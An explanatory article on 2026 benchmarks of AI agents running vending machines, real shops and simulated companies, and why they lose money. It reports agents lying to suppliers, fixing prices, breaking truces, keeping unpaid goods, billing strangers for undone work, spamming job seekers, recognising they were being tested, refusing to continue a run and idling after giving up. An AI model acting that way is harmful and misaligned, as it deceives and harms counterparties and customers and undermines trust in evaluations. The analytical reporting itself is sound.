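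Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor, and that Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. The Grok models, however, went from $35 to $10,537 within a few versions. A model also doesn't have to be expensive to score well. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 in a simulated year that cost about $104 to run, while a year with GPT-6 Astra cost $810.

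According to Andon Labs, the best models stay equally active all year and buy at good prices. In early 2025, by contrast, every leading model became much less active after about 120 days. Long-run coherence no longer seems to hold the top models back, at least in this task.

The agents still have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year. That figure is a projection, not a result a person achieved. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of it. Stock pays for itself quickly in this business, so better suppliers, prices and products are more likely to close the gap than more patience.

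A later entry, Claude Fable 5.2, did less well because it recognized that it was being tested. It came 12th in November 2026, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. (On September's scores, that rank would mean at least about $7,500.) The model recalled details of the original paper, including how the simulation calculates sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed down, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, since the simulation does include suppliers that fail and customers who want refunds.

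Claude Fable 5.2 also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. The small orders could reflect either impatience or distrust of suppliers. A large order costs more now and saves money later, so an impatient agent might avoid it, but a patient agent that expects its suppliers to cheat also has a good reason to keep orders small.

### Lies and cartels

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored on its own balance. Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 against each other in July 2026. The agents knew their rivals were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

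All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol soon proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch story quoted by Reece (2026). *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the story, reports that Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Claude Opus 5 sent an angry email, then matched the $2.14 price. GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the management and asked for Claude Opus 5 to be punished. The management answered every report with the same noncommittal message and never stepped in.

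TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented competing quotes when it bargained with suppliers. It also broke 11 truces with rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. It once noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors anyway. Over the six games, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds.

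GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena contest. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 scored $11,182 when playing alone, which some press reports mistake for a winning Arena score.

#### Was breaking the deal short-sighted?

Breaking a price agreement may bring in early money at the expense of later profits, depending on how the rivals respond.

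Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them and every customer goes to the cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each agent sells 10 bottles and makes $6.50 a day. An agent that drops its price to $2.14 sells all 30 and makes $19.20 on the first day, $12.70 more than before. If the others then start a price war that eliminates everyone's profit, that agent forgoes $6.50 a day and is worse off overall by the second day of the war. But if they only match the new price, each agent makes $6.40 a day. The agent that cut its price then makes 10 cents a day less than it did at $2.15, and it takes 127 days for those losses to cancel its first-day gain.

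Claude Opus 5 did match the price. So an agent that weighted every day of the year equally could have come out ahead by cheating, particularly late in the year. To call GPT-5.6 Sol's betrayal impatient, we would need to know that it expected a price war and went ahead anyway.

### Does refusing a refund cost anything later?

A real shop that never gives refunds saves money now but loses customers over the following months. If the simulation worked the same way, refusing a refund would be an intertemporal choice. If a refund cost $3 and kept a customer who brought in $1 of profit a week, a sensible agent would pay refunds until about three weeks before the end of the year, while an impatient one would refuse them from the start.

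But refusing refunds may carry no penalty in the simulation. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the things that affect sales, but doesn't mention the machine's reputation. If reputation has no effect, every refund lowers the final balance by its full amount, and refusing them all is the best strategy for patient and impatient agents alike. In that case, we can learn a good deal from Claude Opus 5's $8.54 about how it treats customers when it has no incentive to treat them better, but nothing about how it weighs the future.

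Agents can also save money by lying to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, the agent multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its purchase history. Models often make mistakes when recalling prices, so Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

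Dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, though. GPT-6 Astra made the most money of any model and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which came second, lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) described a model that behaved better than earlier versions and earned less. Claude Opus 5.5 also earned less than Claude Opus 5, but its better behavior towards rivals can't be the cause. Although it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, the drop in its earnings came in the solo game, where it had no rivals to collude with.

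Some of the misconduct involved waiting for a later payoff. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a plan by Claude Fable 5 to become a competitor's wholesaler, make the competitor dependent on its supplies, and then dictate the competitor's prices. Whether an agent behaves honestly is a separate question from how much it values the future.

### Real shops

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Andon Labs tested the idea outside simulation in Project Vend. A Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose products, set prices and found suppliers. It paid Andon Labs by the hour for physical work such as restocking. Anthropic chose a small shop because the business is simple, so a failure would be informative.

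The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because of discounts, according to IntuitionLabs. A discount gives up money now for possible goodwill later, so if the agent misjudged that trade-off, it was too patient. More likely, customers talked it into bad deals. *Wall Street Journal* reporters deliberately did this to a similar machine in their office, persuading the agent to give away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

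The second phase, later in 2025, went better. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the business was running so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. Petersson is not a neutral judge, and an office full of AI researchers is a friendly market. In September 2026, Slashdot ran a headline saying that a full-size San Francisco shop run by an Andon Labs agent had no customers and was losing money fast.

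Project Vend ran for months, long enough for the operators to fix mistakes and the shop to benefit. Most other trials with real money have been much shorter. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to promote a phone app. The app gained five users and earned no revenue. The prompt told the agent to grow the business as much as possible "now", so if the agent had favored quick results, it would have been following instructions.

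The same group later gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours (Bottleneck Labs, *7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Almost every agent spent most of its time asleep, one for over 40 hours without a break. These agents had little to wait for, unlike an agent that has invested in something and can sensibly sleep until the returns arrive.

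### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs began a larger trial, MMM-Bench, on November 30, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting, email and a browser. They had to deliver within 24 hours and could not contact potential customers uninvited. They came up with their own business ideas, including same-day funeral programs and reports for building permits.

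All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each one's loss, from $18 to $503. In the table, spending is the loss plus the revenue.

| Model | Sales | Total revenue | Average spending per business | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 |

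GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent the least. It had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, which was correct, since a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs thinks the model reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

It would be hard for any investment to pay off in a 77-hour trial. Suppose an agent spends $300 on a website and advertising, and the business then makes $20 a day. When the trial ends it has earned back $64, so it ranks below an agent that did nothing, with a loss of $236. It would break even on day 15 and be $7,000 ahead after a year. Advertising also tends to improve as the advertiser learns which customers respond, and three days is little time to learn that.

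An agent may therefore have ranked low without running its businesses badly, and a high rank doesn't show whether it was patient. GPT-6.2 Astra's caution suited the 77 hours but would have been a poor way to start a company meant to last.

More time might not have saved the other businesses either. Claude Fable 5.2 took in about 41 cents for every dollar it spent. According to Faisal, 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, with the same prices and costs, it would have taken in about $1,640 and spent $1,710, still a small loss, though a few repeat customers could have turned it into a profit.

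## Do agents accept early costs for later returns?

An agent that buys stock for a vending machine usually earns the money back within a few weeks. In 2026, two research groups built simulations in which returns take longer and the offer that pays most today is often a bad one. In YC-Bench, an agent runs a small contracting company for a year and does best by staying with a few clients until they trust it. In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a software company for 500 days and has to spend heavily before it earns much. The strongest models accepted early costs in both simulations and sometimes made large profits. Most of the others lost money, but a preference for early payoffs only partly explains their behavior.

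### How trust pays off

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts each agent in charge of a company with $200,000 and eight employees, whom the agent cannot fire or replace. The agent picks jobs from a market, assigns employees to them, and moves the clock forward to the next event. Each job has a fee, an amount of work and a deadline. If a job is late, the company earns nothing, pays a penalty of 35 percent of the advertised fee, and loses prestige, which the agent needs to get better-paid jobs. The company pays wages at the start of each month, and the run ends if its balance drops below zero.

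The market has six clients, and every finished job builds trust with the client who offered it. At full trust, that client's jobs take half as much work. About 30 percent of jobs are open only to companies the client already trusts, and these pay more. Working for one client slightly lowers trust with the others, so an agent that spreads its work evenly never builds much trust with any client.

Each finished job also raises the pay of everyone who worked on it by about 1 percent, so an employee who worked on a hundred jobs would earn at least twice as much. At the midpoints of the published ranges, a company without trust could earn roughly $49,000 a month at first and would pay about $47,000 in wages, leaving almost no margin. Its income can grow later because employees get faster with practice and prestige raises fees. If its jobs took half the work, its income would roughly double.

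Suppose, for example, that the team completes 300 units of work a day and can take either of two 900-unit jobs. One pays $9,000 and comes from a client the agent won't work for again. The other pays $6,000 and comes from a client the agent plans to keep. Each finished job for the second client makes that client's next job 90 units smaller, until the jobs are half their original size.

| Job for the client it keeps | Units of work | Days | Income per day |
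|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 3.0 | $2,000 |
| Second | 810 | 2.7 | $2,222 |
| Third | 720 | 2.4 | $2,500 |
| Fourth | 630 | 2.1 | $2,857 |
| Fifth | 540 | 1.8 | $3,333 |
| Sixth and later | 450 | 1.5 | $4,000 |

An agent that always takes the higher fee, a $9,000 job from a new client, earns $3,000 a day. An agent that stays with one client is $6,600 behind after four jobs, catches up on day 18, and then pulls ahead by $1,000 a day. Over 260 working days, it earns about $1.02 million, against $780,000 for the agent that takes the higher fees. Only an agent that discounts future income by more than about 8 percent per working day would prefer the higher fees. Models' choices between two payments imply much lower discount rates.

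#### Clients who cheat

About a third of the clients are hostile. They advertise attractive fees, then at least triple the work once the agent has accepted. In the example, a $9,000 job from a hostile client would grow to 2,700 units, or nine days of work. With a seven-day deadline, the agent would lose a week and pay a $3,150 penalty.

The fee for a job from a hostile client never arrives, so even an impatient agent that understood this would refuse the job, and accepting it isn't a trade between early and later money. The simulation doesn't label hostile clients, but the agent's instructions warn that some clients are unreliable and tell it to check each client's record of failures. An agent that keeps accepting hostile clients' jobs has failed either to learn from that record or to act on it.

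### A million dollars or bankruptcy

He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. The table combines the average results from their online leaderboard with their counts of the agents' actions.

| Who ran the company | Average final funds | Notes written per 100 turns | Inspections per accepted job | Jobs in progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 5.6 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
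| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 2.7 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.00 million | 10.6 | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | $409,000 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $203,000 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $138,000 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $104,000 | 4.6 | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | $91,000 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $66,000 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.1 |
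| GPT-5.4 Nano | $39,000 | 0.0 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $25,000 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Greedy rule | $0 | – | – | – |

In the paper, seven models ended below their starting capital of $200,000 on average. Only six did on the leaderboard, where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite finished just above that amount. Of the 36 runs, 14 ended in bankruptcy according to the paper, but 10 according to the leaderboard. None of the top three models went bankrupt.

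The top models settled on one or two clients early and moved ahead of the other models after about 60 days. Most other models ended at a trust level of 1 or 2 out of 5 with most clients, which kept them out of the best-paid jobs. He and colleagues also read the notes from 30 runs by ten of the models. The agent kept a list of clients to favor in only six of those runs, and in about two thirds of them it never listed a client to avoid.

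Half of the models accepted hostile jobs more often than they would have by chance. The top three accepted them at about a quarter of the next best model's rate. After detecting that a job had grown since they accepted it, they wrote a rule to refuse that client in future. According to He and colleagues, failure to spot hostile clients caused 47 percent of the bankruptcies.

The greedy rule is a rule-based baseline that each turn takes the job with the highest fee, puts all eight employees on it and moves the clock forward. It went bankrupt in all three runs, so always taking the best immediate offer is a very bad strategy here. Gemini 3 Flash followed almost the same routine. It took 12 hostile jobs and failed at all of them, yet it never went bankrupt and nearly doubled its money on average. Much of the greedy rule's trouble therefore probably came from which jobs it chose.

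Beating this baseline doesn't show that a model plans well. A more useful baseline would be a fixed rule that stays with whichever client has the best record and never returns to a client after a failure. If that rule earned a million dollars, matching the top models' results would require only following a simple policy consistently. He and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so we can't tell how much the best models did beyond that.

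### Writing a rule and following it

The agent can see only its last 20 turns. To remember anything older, it has to write notes on a scratchpad that stays in its prompt. He et al. call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. The three best models wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, while eight of the other nine wrote fewer than one.

This is a correlation, and more capable models may be better at both taking notes and choosing jobs. To test whether the notes themselves made the difference, He and colleagues would have to run the top models without a scratchpad, or give the weaker models Claude Opus 4.6's notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also a clear exception, since it wrote notes more often than GLM-5 and still lost about half its money.

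Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. In roughly the first ten turns, it worked out how long jobs really took. By about turn 20 it was routinely doing one job at a time, and by turn 25 it had flagged the hostile clients. For the rest of the year it chose jobs that built trust. But in its worst run, which ended with $750,000, it accepted a job in August from a client on its own blacklist.

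In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a job was feasible and a rule to do one job at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four jobs without inspecting them. It averaged about seven jobs at once over the run and peaked at 16. Employees split their time between jobs, so a team that divides itself evenly among seven three-day jobs finishes none of them before day 21, too late for any deadline of a week or two. Doing the same jobs one after another would bring in the first fee on day 3, so wanting early fees can't justify doing them all at once.

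He and colleagues describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. But their instruction to "run multiple tasks concurrently when possible" may have contributed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself the better rule but followed the prompt instead. They also instructed the agent to maximize both funds and prestige, although only funds count, and didn't include an end date in the prompt. An agent still building trust in December would therefore be following its instructions, even though that effort would be wasted under the simulation's scoring.

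Grok 4.20 recognized its problems but did little about them. It recorded in its notes that the company had a month of cash left. With six days of cash remaining, it took a job from a client whose jobs it had never completed successfully. It also left another job unfinished for 81 days without cancelling it. The client was very unlikely to provide the quick money that a company about to miss payroll has good reason to want.

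He and colleagues also tested whether agents did better when they could see more of their history, giving four models the last 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns. Three did best with 30, and GPT-5.4 Mini's final balance was 123 percent higher with 30 turns than with 20. With 40 or 50 turns, results fell sharply. GPT-5.4 did best with only 20. With 30, it never learned to accept, staff and start a job in a single turn, and it completed less than half as much work. Each setting had only three runs, so which length came out best may be partly luck, but a longer memory clearly didn't bring steady improvement.

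### A company that pays before it earns

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent writes and runs programs to search the company's records, set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients. It can take any number of actions each week. Its score depends only on the company's cash on day 500, and the run ends early if the balance falls below zero.

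Almost every useful expense pays off late. Advertising brings in subscribers who pay every 30 days. Research projects improve the product after a random wait and by a random amount, and studies of the market take time to complete. The damage from cutting costs is late too. A customer's satisfaction follows a moving average:

satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × today's experience

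Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly opinions change. If it were 0.9, only about half of a change in service would show up in satisfaction after a week. Low satisfaction gradually harms the company's reputation, so the same advertising brings in fewer customers. Customers who no longer find the product worth its price generally leave only when their next payment is due. An agent that cuts support and development therefore has more cash immediately, but much of the damage takes a month or more to appear.

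Putting off improvements and catching up later is also expensive. When the company spends x dollars in a day on improving the product for one group of customers, the gain in quality is proportional to ln(1 + x/5,000). Spending $5,000 on each of two days therefore produces about a quarter more quality gain than spending $10,000 on one day (2 × ln 2 = 1.39, compared with ln 3 = 1.10).

Improvements lose value as competitors catch up. Each time a competitor moves, it may match 20 to 50 percent of the company's accumulated general improvements, and this matching raises customers' expectations. Competitors are slower to copy improvements aimed at a single customer group. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

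The agent can also put advertisements in the product, which is the most direct way to trade later income for early income. The advertisements bring in money every day but make the product less attractive, so customers are more likely to leave. An impatient agent should show many advertisements and spend little on support.

### Twelve million dollars, or nothing

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each. The table shows some of the results. A model's best run is the one that ended with the most cash.

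| Who ran the company | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 of 3 | 414 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $43,598 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
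| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |
| Fixed rule | $15,756,408 | – | 500 |

Only the first three models ended any run with more than they started with, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Reporting the best run makes the leading models look more dependable than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, and its average was about $3.8 million if those runs are counted as zero.

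All the runs used the same random seed, which determines the simulation's chance events, so each model faced much the same market three times. The wide spread between runs shows how much small differences in an agent's decisions can affect the results, but we don't know whether the winning strategies would work in another market. The published results also leave out GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current models may do better.

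#### The rule that beat every model

The fixed rule, also a rule-based baseline, sells three plans at $12, $25 and $55 and targets only one group of customers. It spends $6,200 a day on development from the start and adds $750 a day of advertising from day 20, after spending about $120,000 on development. Without any income, its $1 million would last less than five months. The rule stops this spending if cash falls to a set floor, but floors of $100,000 and $300,000 gave the same result, so its balance probably never fell to $300,000.

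The rule's success shows that heavy early spending could pay off in this market, but not that a simple plan made in advance would have beaten the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rule on the same seed and reported the best one, whereas each model had three attempts. The rule also used the simulator's own table, which the agents didn't have, to pick the advertising channel that worked best for its customers. A fairer test would choose the rule on some seeds and compare it with the models on others.

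The agents could probably have made much more money. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could finish with up to $2.2 billion by serving all 26 customer groups. This is a rough guess, since they took a far more optimistic total and multiplied it by 0.49 to allow for practical difficulties. No strategy has come close to it.

The results have also changed a great deal since Chen and colleagues first released them. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* gives the earlier best runs as $47.15 million for Claude Fable 5, $27.8 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. All three beat the fixed rule, whose $15.76 million has not changed. In those earlier tests, Claude Fable 5 refused to continue one of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in its other two. GPT-5.5's best completed run now ends with $33,260, although its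 cash reached $6.58 million partway through a run. The claim that no model can beat a simple rule is therefore fairly fragile.

### Save, harvest or keep investing?

Claude Fable 5 accepted the largest early loss that Chen and colleagues describe in detail. In its best run, its cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as the model paid for customers, development and computing capacity. The balance later grew to about 20 times that amount, falling and recovering several times along the way as the model tried different prices and products. On Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, the same model's balance rose fairly steadily once the model had found good suppliers.

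Claude Fable 5 also put 88 percent of its development money into improvements for particular customer groups, which were likely to last because competitors are slower to catch up there. Claude Opus 4.8 put in 51 percent and Grok 4.20 put in 11 percent. An agent might do this because it expects competitors to copy general improvements, or simply because it has found a group that pays well.

Claude Opus 4.7 cut back early. In its best run, it repeatedly decided to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and it finished with about 7 percent of what it started with. It may have been unwilling to accept early costs for later returns, but trying to avoid bankruptcy explains its choices at least as well. Holding on to cash brings no early reward, because only the final balance counts. And a company that is nearly out of money should protect it even if its owner is perfectly patient, since bankruptcy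 would end the run before any later returns arrived. Claude Opus 4.7's mistake may have been to keep protecting its cash while the company had too few customers to cover its costs.

Claude Opus 4.8 quickly built a large customer base, then let it run down to zero around the middle of the simulation. Chen and colleagues describe this as a turn to harvesting, which means cutting back on investment while collecting what existing customers still pay. The agent listed about 16,000 customers whose payments had just come due in code it wrote on day 231. About 85 percent of them had cancelled. All 10,613 of the newer customers on one of its plans had left.

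Some harvesting makes sense near the end because the simulation is scored on its end date, but having no customers with about half the simulation left is much harder to justify. The customers may have become too expensive to keep, but Claude Fable 5 still had thousands of paying customers in the last weeks of the same simulation.

GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster and had let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420. This may have cost it little. On day 469, Claude Fable 5 had 7,061 customers, and its central forecast was that they would add only about $16,000 to its balance of nearly $12.6 million over the remaining weeks. If GPT-5.6 Sol's customers had also become worth this little, letting them go 80 days before the end was reasonable.

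Claude Fable 5 kept revising its plans until the end. Its program from day 469 calculated the final balance under several assumptions about how many customers would leave. The program also included a cut in operations spending, which covers customer support, from $35,000 a week to $7,000 in the last week. That is a sensible saving when the run is scored on its balance at the end date. The central forecast was $12.60 million, and the run ended with $12.63 million.

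### Could the agents see what was coming?

An agent has a good reason to accept an early cost only if it has some idea of what will follow. Every week, Chen and colleagues asked each agent to predict its cash four weeks ahead, then compared the prediction with the actual balance. For the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had much smaller percentage errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. These three weaker models went bankrupt in every run.

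This fits the idea that weaker agents invest badly because they misjudge the results, but doing badly may also partly cause the poor forecasts. An error of $50,000 is 5 percent of a $1 million balance and 50 percent of a $100,000 balance, so a company heading for bankruptcy will have larger percentage errors than a healthy one even if both miss by the same dollar amount. Grok 4.20 lasted only 36 days on average, so it had little money left when its first forecasts came due. The comparison also covers only five models.

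Chen and colleagues measured two other habits of the stronger agents. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 spent a larger share of their advertising money on the channel that worked best for each customer group, which the agents could learn only from past results. The three weaker models did worse than the 20 percent expected from choosing among the five channels at random. The two stronger models also used the word "if" more often in their notes. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of planning for different outcomes, and they quote notes that contain such plans. But counting one word is a crude measure, and longer notes could contain more uses of "if" without any better planning.

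### What if the company has only 50 days?

If long delays were the main difficulty, the agents should do better in a shorter simulation. Chen and colleagues tested this by cutting the simulation to 50 days and telling the agents to maximize their cash over that period. None of the models they tested finished with more than $1 million. In the earlier results, only GPT-5.5 had made a profit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are weak at coordinating decisions even for a short-term goal. But making a profit in 50 days may be nearly impossible. A customer who joins after day 20 doesn't reach a 30-day renewal before the run ends, and money spent on research may pay off too late or not at all. Claude Fable 5 was about $374,000 down on day 30 of its best 500-day run, so a company on its way to $12.6 million might also have failed the 50-day test.

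The best plan could be to spend almost nothing, as in the 77-hour trial of real businesses. To judge the agents, we would need to know how well the fixed rule and an idle company do over the same period. Comparing each model's early spending in the two versions would also help, because an agent that takes the end date into account should invest much less with 50 days than with 500, whether or not it makes a profit.

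### The same model with different software

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and context, also affected how well the agents ran the company. For their main results, Chen and colleagues used a simple harness they built after finding that two publicly available ones, OpenCode and Pi, didn't manage the context reliably for 500 days. Their harness lets the agent run commands and edit files. At the start of each simulated week, it clears the record of earlier actions and keeps only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit.

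They then ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. Both agents took far fewer actions per simulated day and ended up with less money. The Decoder reports the same result from the earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex.

Chen and colleagues suspect that these tools' built-in instructions are to blame, because they are meant for writing software. A programmer's assistant should finish a task and stop, while the head of a company has to keep looking for problems and opportunities. Differences in how the tools handle memory could also explain the result. Running Claude Code with different built-in instructions but the same memory system would separate the two explanations.

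## Do agents fail through impatience, bad forecasts or lost coherence?

An agent that ends a simulated year with little money may have given too little weight to the later months. It may also have misjudged what would pay off, lost track of its plan or made mistakes when placing orders. Each cause should produce different evidence and require a different fix.

| Cause | Sign | Change that should help |
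|---|---|---|
| Low weight on later payoffs | The agent expects a larger gain later and still takes the smaller one now | Bringing the later payoff forward |
| Wrong beliefs about delayed effects | The choice fits the agent's forecast, but the forecast is wrong | Giving the agent the right forecast |
| Forgetting or drifting from the plan | The agent had a sound plan earlier and no longer follows it | Putting the plan back in front of the agent |
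| Plain execution errors | The agent has the right plan at hand, but its action doesn't carry it out | Checking actions before they take effect |

A long task doesn't always strain an agent's memory, and an agent can stop following its plan even when its whole history is still in its context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes between the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can process at once, and whether information carries over from one session to the next.

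An agent that predicts a large later gain but doesn't pursue it might be impatient, or it might have failed to use its prediction when choosing. To tell which, a researcher has to change one factor and see whether the agent's choice changes.

### Two reasons for the same refusal

Suppose a shop can spend $1,000 on emergency stock today to keep a customer whose orders will bring in $1,500 in 60 days. Agent A doesn't discount future money, but it forecasts only $900 from this customer. Agent B forecasts the full $1,500 but discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.01 per day, so it values that money at 1,500 / 1.6, or about $938, today. Both agents keep the $1,000, and their accounts look the same today and 60 days later.

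If the shop's owner guarantees the $1,500, Agent A spends the money and Agent B still refuses. If the customer's payment moves up to tomorrow instead, Agent B values it at $1,485 and spends the money, while Agent A still expects $900 and refuses.

A third agent could decide to buy the stock and then forget to order it. Its accounts would match the other two agents' accounts, even though neither discounting nor a bad forecast caused its failure.

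### Agents that stop acting

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), each agent runs the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million, and if its cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Each month, the agent can close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or pass. New money takes one to six months to arrive and is harder to raise when the economy is weak, so a careful agent builds a reserve in good times.

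Han and colleagues report that only 16 percent of the runs lasted all 132 months, although the survival rates they list for the 11 models average about 19 percent. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions turned bad. Two experienced finance professionals survived every time. They closed the books in 94 percent of months and built a large reserve in the first 20 months.

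GPT-5.4 explored the company's situation at the start, then passed in 99 percent of months until the money ran out, after 43 months on average. Impatience is a poor explanation for this because passing brought no early reward. Borrowing would have, since a loan supplies cash within six months and costs interest for years afterwards. An impatient finance chief should borrow heavily, but GPT-5.4 raised only $1.7 million in loans on average, compared with $76 million for the two professionals.

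Agents also became less active in *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), an online-shop counterpart to the lending simulation, EnterpriseArena. Eight models each ran a shop for 365 days, three times in each of two harnesses, making 48 runs in total. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and lists products that suppliers ship directly to customers. It pays the supplier as soon as an order comes in, but the customer's money arrives later, as do most refunds and bad reviews.

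The best of the 16 combinations of model and harness, Qwen3.7-Max in the Hermes harness, averaged about 59,000 yuan, or 27.3 percent of the 218,000 yuan averaged by three people who had never run an online shop. A rule-based baseline made about 24,000 yuan, which was more than six of the combinations did.

To see whether agents kept working, Shi and colleagues looked at each run's least active 30 days. The agents acted in 11 to 99 percent of their decision periods on average during those days, depending on the model and harness. The people used their tools in every scheduled decision period. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods. It gave up future sales without gaining anything sooner, much like the agent that reported its vending machine fees to the FBI.

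But an agent can stay active and still do badly. In the simpler harness, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in over 99 percent of periods even in its least active month, yet it ended with less than a fifth of what the people made. Agents also don't always collapse over long periods. In *FM-Bench* (2026), every model got through 20 simulated years of running a football club, while scripted baselines failed in seven of nine runs.

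### False beliefs that last

Qwen3.5-397B was much more active than GPT-5.4 in the lending simulation, but it survived only one of five runs. It made an optimistic plan in the first month without checking the company's records, then kept asking for new forecasts. The forecasting tool uses assumptions that the agent supplies, so each forecast could confirm the plan. The agent never closed the books, which would have given it accurate figures, and it put off raising money until it had almost run out of cash. Its choices were consistent with its forecasts, as we would expect if a wrong belief caused the failure.

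The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B survived four of five runs. This suggests that a large model's general ability doesn't protect it from a bad plan, though five runs are only weak evidence that small models are better finance chiefs.

A false belief does more damage when the agent saves it and relies on it for months. In one MerchantBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, and it cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In the simulation, each product has its own demand, so removing one does nothing for the others. The agent may have been willing to give up early sales for later ones, but these cuts could not produce the later sales.

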